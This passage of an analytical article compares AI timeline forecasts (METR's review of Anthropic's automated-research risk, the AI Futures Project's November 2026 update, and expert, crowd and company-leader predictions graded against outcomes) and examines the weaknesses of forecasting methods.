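Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks. He agreed with many of the conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

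The risk he describes is real, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment on the most important points. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

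The same day, METR published a narrower finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is about what results if AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up, counted in doublings (2^0.8, or 1.74). By their estimate, the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though their earlier grading had put AI's speed-up of research far behind it.

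All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, with medians between May and November, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The project's updates use different milestones, so the medians in the rows below aren't directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
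|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland about early 2031 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors, May to November 2027 |

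In April Kokotajlo expected the automated coder in mid-2028, but in November he expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

The authors used several methods to reach the new dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
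| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone makes progress run away | Sometime in 2027 |
| The project's own simulation, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method deserves the most caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The authors discarded the runs without one, more than 96% of the total, and took the date from the rest. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because growth since May looked less explosive.

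This treats METR's rough estimate as fact. Suppose a reader believed the original 4%, and thought METR's finding was five times as likely if the large speed-up was real as if it was not. She should then give the speed-up about a 17% chance. The authors would reply that the model was wrong, for which they list several possible reasons, and that its 4% therefore deserves little weight. But if the model was wrong in August, it is also doubtful as a guide to which of its runs to believe in November.

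The simpler extrapolations avoid that problem, but most of them rely on the same year of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In December 2025 the project suggested a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Anthropic's acceleration was about 13 months old in November 2026, so by that rule it would continue until around the end of 2027. The new medians fall shortly before then.

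Other observers disagreed about how much METR's report should change a forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the large revisions showed that people had ignored what the companies were already reporting. Naam argued that the original scenario, like METR's chart, overstated what AI could do in real research. The 80%-success time horizon on OpenAI's internal work had grown far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected.

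The November forecast requires AI to match the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, and the authors infer progress in research judgment mostly from benchmarks and employees' reports.

The forecast may also never get a fair test, because it assumes no "substantial" slowdown in AI development. The update calls for an industry-wide pause, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry in September to slow down. If companies do so and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the condition will have failed and the forecast dates won't count as wrong. If the slowdown is milder, people will disagree about whether it was "substantial".

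## The forecasts compared

Experts, superforecasters, crowds and company leaders have all forecast AI's skill at mathematics and programming, its revenue and its effect on jobs. They seldom answered exactly the same question, but on the seven subjects below the questions were similar enough to compare their answers. The years in parentheses are when the forecasters answered.

| Subject | Forecasts | Outcome |
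|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% (2022) | Reached in July 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts 75% and public 50% by 2030, Todd 32% by the end of 2026 (2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Solving a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers 50% by about 2054 (2024), Todd 7% by December 2027, crowd 5% during 2026 (2026) | OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026 |
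| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue | Superforecasters $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026, *AI 2027* $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026 (2025) | $100 billion together by July 2026, about $65 billion for Anthropic alone in September |
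| Share of work that AI assists | Most panelists about 4% at the end of 2025, Todd 12% by 2027 (2025) | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Jobs and economic output | Most forecasters no large effect by now, Dario Amodei up to half of entry-level office jobs gone within five years (2025) | No large effect by late 2026 |

Most forecasts of AI capabilities were too low or too late, but forecasts of little change in jobs and output have held up so far. Forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the group figures don't show. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2025 a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

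### Who was furthest off

Todd ranked the groups in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, though he thinks only slightly. When they promised something in six months, a person who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

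Whether an error counts as "a little" depends on how we measure it. In 2025 the experts expected AI to take about five years to score 75% on FrontierMath. It took little more than one, so they overestimated the wait at least fourfold. By Todd's rule the leaders underestimated their waits by up to threefold, which is not much better. In calendar time the difference is larger, with the experts off by about four years and the leaders by about one. But the leaders were mostly predicting months ahead, and a six-month forecast can be too long by at most six months.

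Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, a claim many readers dismissed as company hype. He now thinks that about three of the article's figures for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too low. Of the formal forecasts he later made for the panel, three fell inside his intervals and two were much too slow. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

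Todd blames his misses partly on expecting a pace midway between the pre-2024 pace and the faster pace since. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a forecaster who made that mistake would have expected 11.5 points a year instead of 15, and would have been only about 5 points too low after 18 months, or four months behind. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than a year behind, so that mistake can't be the whole reason unless FrontierMath scores rose much faster than the index.

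The other mistake Todd admits, treating small gains on low scores as small steps, could cause much larger forecasting errors. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, extending a straight line gives 16% three years later. If the odds instead keep doubling every six months, the score reaches 25% after 18 months and 73% after three years. This mistake is large enough to explain the FrontierMath miss. Todd thinks he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025.

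### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

Todd's comparison mostly covers test scores, time horizons, revenue and use at work. On questions like these, forecasts that are too low are proven wrong first. His list also leans toward mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest.

Other lists give different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers to a survey about 2025 with the scores at the end of that year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. The forecasters already knew how much o3 had improved on FrontierMath,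 and they were forecasting less than a year ahead. Still, their accuracy on FrontierMath shows that forecasters don't always underestimate AI.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. Its writer warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

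Todd's comparison relies heavily on FrontierMath. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the answers, and the rise to 94% fits with the progress on open problems, whose answers nobody had.

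Selecting different forecasts can give the opposite impression, that people always expect too much of AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that failed or are still open. Its oldest is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years.

### Predictions by company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Five of its eleven predictions had come due by September 2026, and it counted one as correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The table lists the four it counted as wrong, with the Altman and Musk predictions in the site's own short wording.

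| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In March 2025, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Not by September 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" | Companies used agents, but with mixed results |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025" | No such system |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | In 2016, that deep learning would beat radiologists within five years | The number of American radiologists grew |

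The wording of Amodei's prediction comes from a paraphrase on an anonymous site, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), which adds that he expected AI to write essentially all code within a year. The prediction's accuracy depends heavily on whose code he meant. Observer reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, put the AI-written share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026. Anthropic later gave a lower figure, over 80% of the code it merged in May. So even at the company with the most reason to use the tool, the share was probably still below 90% more than a year after the prediction. That is still close to Todd's rule of six to 18 months. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months.

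Whether Altman's prediction was right depends on what it means to "join the workforce". Programmers were using agents for real work in 2025, but according to Observer, a shopping agent that OpenAI tested with Walmart had disappointing results. Musk's prediction is even harder to judge, because no test would settle whether a machine is smarter than any human. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by then but still couldn't fold laundry as fast as a shop employee.

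Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said it was ["completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists"], and that people should stop training them. The site graded this by whether AI had displaced radiologists, which is a different claim, because a program could read scans better than a doctor without reducing the number of doctors. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

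In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), Hinton accepts that he was wrong and gives two reasons. When AI makes scans cheaper to read, hospitals do more scans, so they don't need fewer radiologists. He had also based his picture of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. Knowing more about neural networks would not have corrected either mistake.

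Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted AI's recent success with unsolved mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### A forecaster that grades itself every year

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Since 2018 it has graded 33 predictions as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong (State of AI Report, 2026). That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

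The predictions from 2025 did worse than usual, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the reasons. A Chinese lab did reach the top of a major leaderboard when Kimi K3 led a web-development ranking in July. Agents reported scientific discoveries, but scientists disagreed on whether they were significant, so that prediction was only partly right. No large retailer reported that AI agents made more than 5% of its online sales.

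The review's staff grade their own predictions, and some of their verdicts look generous. They predicted that an image-recognition model would match the record with a tenth of the parameters, and marked this correct when a model fell slightly short of the record with about a fifth of them. They also marked their prediction of an AI song in the charts correct because of "Heart on My Sleeve", which a person had written and sung. Downgrading both to partly right only lowers the score from 57% to 56%. The bigger weakness is that the predictions come without probabilities, so readers can't check their calibration.

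The errors run in the opposite direction from Todd's. Of the 23 wrong predictions, 22 were about things that hadn't happened a year later. The other was that investment in humanoid robots would fall, and it more than doubled. Several of the 22 came true afterward. One, in the 2018 review, was that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China, which had happened by 2022. When a prediction that something will happen within a year is wrong, it is almost always because the thing didn't happen in time, so these errors don't show that the staff are more optimistic than Todd's forecasters.

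According to the review, each prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline. But one of its nine predictions for 2027 gives no threshold and reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

### Abilities and their effects

In Thubron's *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*, Altman calls OpenAI "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now. According to *Šéf ChatGPT*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, he also expected the world to change quickly after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and says it didn't because of the economy's enormous inertia. He compares this to how people kept renting films from Blockbuster for years after Netflix started mailing DVDs.

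In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania also distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which he thinks has clearly been right, from the prediction that it will transform the world. Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages: a system first has an ability, companies then put it to use, and it changes the economy only later. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

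Revenue complicates this because it is an economic result that forecasters underestimated as badly as some test scores. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of the world's output, so AI companies' revenue can grow several times faster than forecasters expected before it shows up in national statistics. A better dividing line may be between what AI companies control, including what they sell, and what depends on how everyone else reorganizes their work.

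Some forecasts about jobs could also still prove right. Amodei warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%, and the five years end in 2030. At the end of 2025, 5.7% of recent American graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.4% of all workers, according to Observer. But according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, one study found that the trouble in the occupations most exposed to AI began before ChatGPT.

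According to that article, both men softened their predictions as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors may prefer hearing that AI raises productivity to hearing that it causes mass unemployment. But we would also expect an honest forecaster to make this change, since researchers at Yale have found no major shift in the most exposed jobs. A forecaster's incentives are a reason to check the forecast against its outcome, but we can rarely tell from them which way to correct it. Todd had an incentive too, because he had publicly argued for an early date before he concluded that most people's dates were too late.

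### Weaknesses of the methods

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting AGI. The last column gives a case where each weakness has already mattered.

| Method | Main weaknesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | Answers depend on the wording, and AI experts have no record of predicting AGI | Dates for two similar milestones differ by decades |
| Crowds and markets | Narrow targets, money tied up for years, and few traders on distant questions, so rich ones can move the price | A "weakly general AI" question that requires a 1980s video game |
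| Computing-power models | Small changes in the assumptions move the date by decades, and no one has independently replicated the models | Cotra's estimate of progress in algorithms |
| Extending trends | Can't foresee a break, and tests lose their value once developers train for them | METR ran out of long enough tasks |

They rate specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as the least robust kinds of evidence. They rate investment, growth in computing power and the general shift toward earlier dates as the most robust. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, not how accurate it has been.

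The high rating for the shift toward earlier dates is debatable. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more convincing because several independent methods agree, but they also warn that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The methods also share data, such as METR's time horizons, which the AI Futures Project's models and some of the panel's questions use. If METR's tasks overstate what AI can do in real work, several forecasts will be too early.

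Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in the number of components on a computer chip became a target for the industry, and he called it more or less self-fulfilling. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may attract investment that speeds up its development, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

### Biased toward slow progress, or surprised once?

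Forecasters may tend to expect too little progress, or they may have been unlucky because one unexpected advance raised every measure at the same time. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that an international panel, which reviews AI every five years, concluded that few people had predicted where AI would be today. This conclusion fits both explanations.

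If a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of five outcomes that would mean fast progress, the chance that all five happen depends on how they are related. It is about 1 in 3,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 5 if they all depend entirely on the same advance.

The misses came at different times, though. Crowds underestimated mathematics scores in 2022, after a surprise at Google. The 2022 tournament's participants underestimated the scores of the following years, and the panel that started in 2025 has already underestimated scores too. If we count these as three separate surprises, each with a 20% chance, the chance of all three falls to 0.8%. Larger language models contributed to all of them, but training models to reason at length, which was new in 2024, also contributed a lot to the most recent. So they were probably more than one surprise, but not three fully separate ones.

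Forecasts made since then are a better test, because forecasters already knew about the faster pace. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert still expected AI to reach an eight-hour 80% horizon around 2030, although even METR's older trend reaches it in 2027. If AI gets there on METR's schedule, it will be hard to attribute the experts' error to the surprise of 2024, but if progress slows down, their caution will look justified.

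Forecasts on subjects where progress has different causes would also help test whether the panel underestimates AI progress in general. If it does, its 2030 forecasts for driverless cars should be too low as well. The evidence so far is against this, since AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry and programs to master video games earlier than they did. This suggests a narrower habit of underestimating AI on work that a computer can check.

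The cleanest test would be to choose, say, 20 unrelated questions in advance and grade them all on the same day. If forecasters have no bias, about 10 results should be above the median forecasts, and 15 or more would be above them by chance only about 2% of the time.
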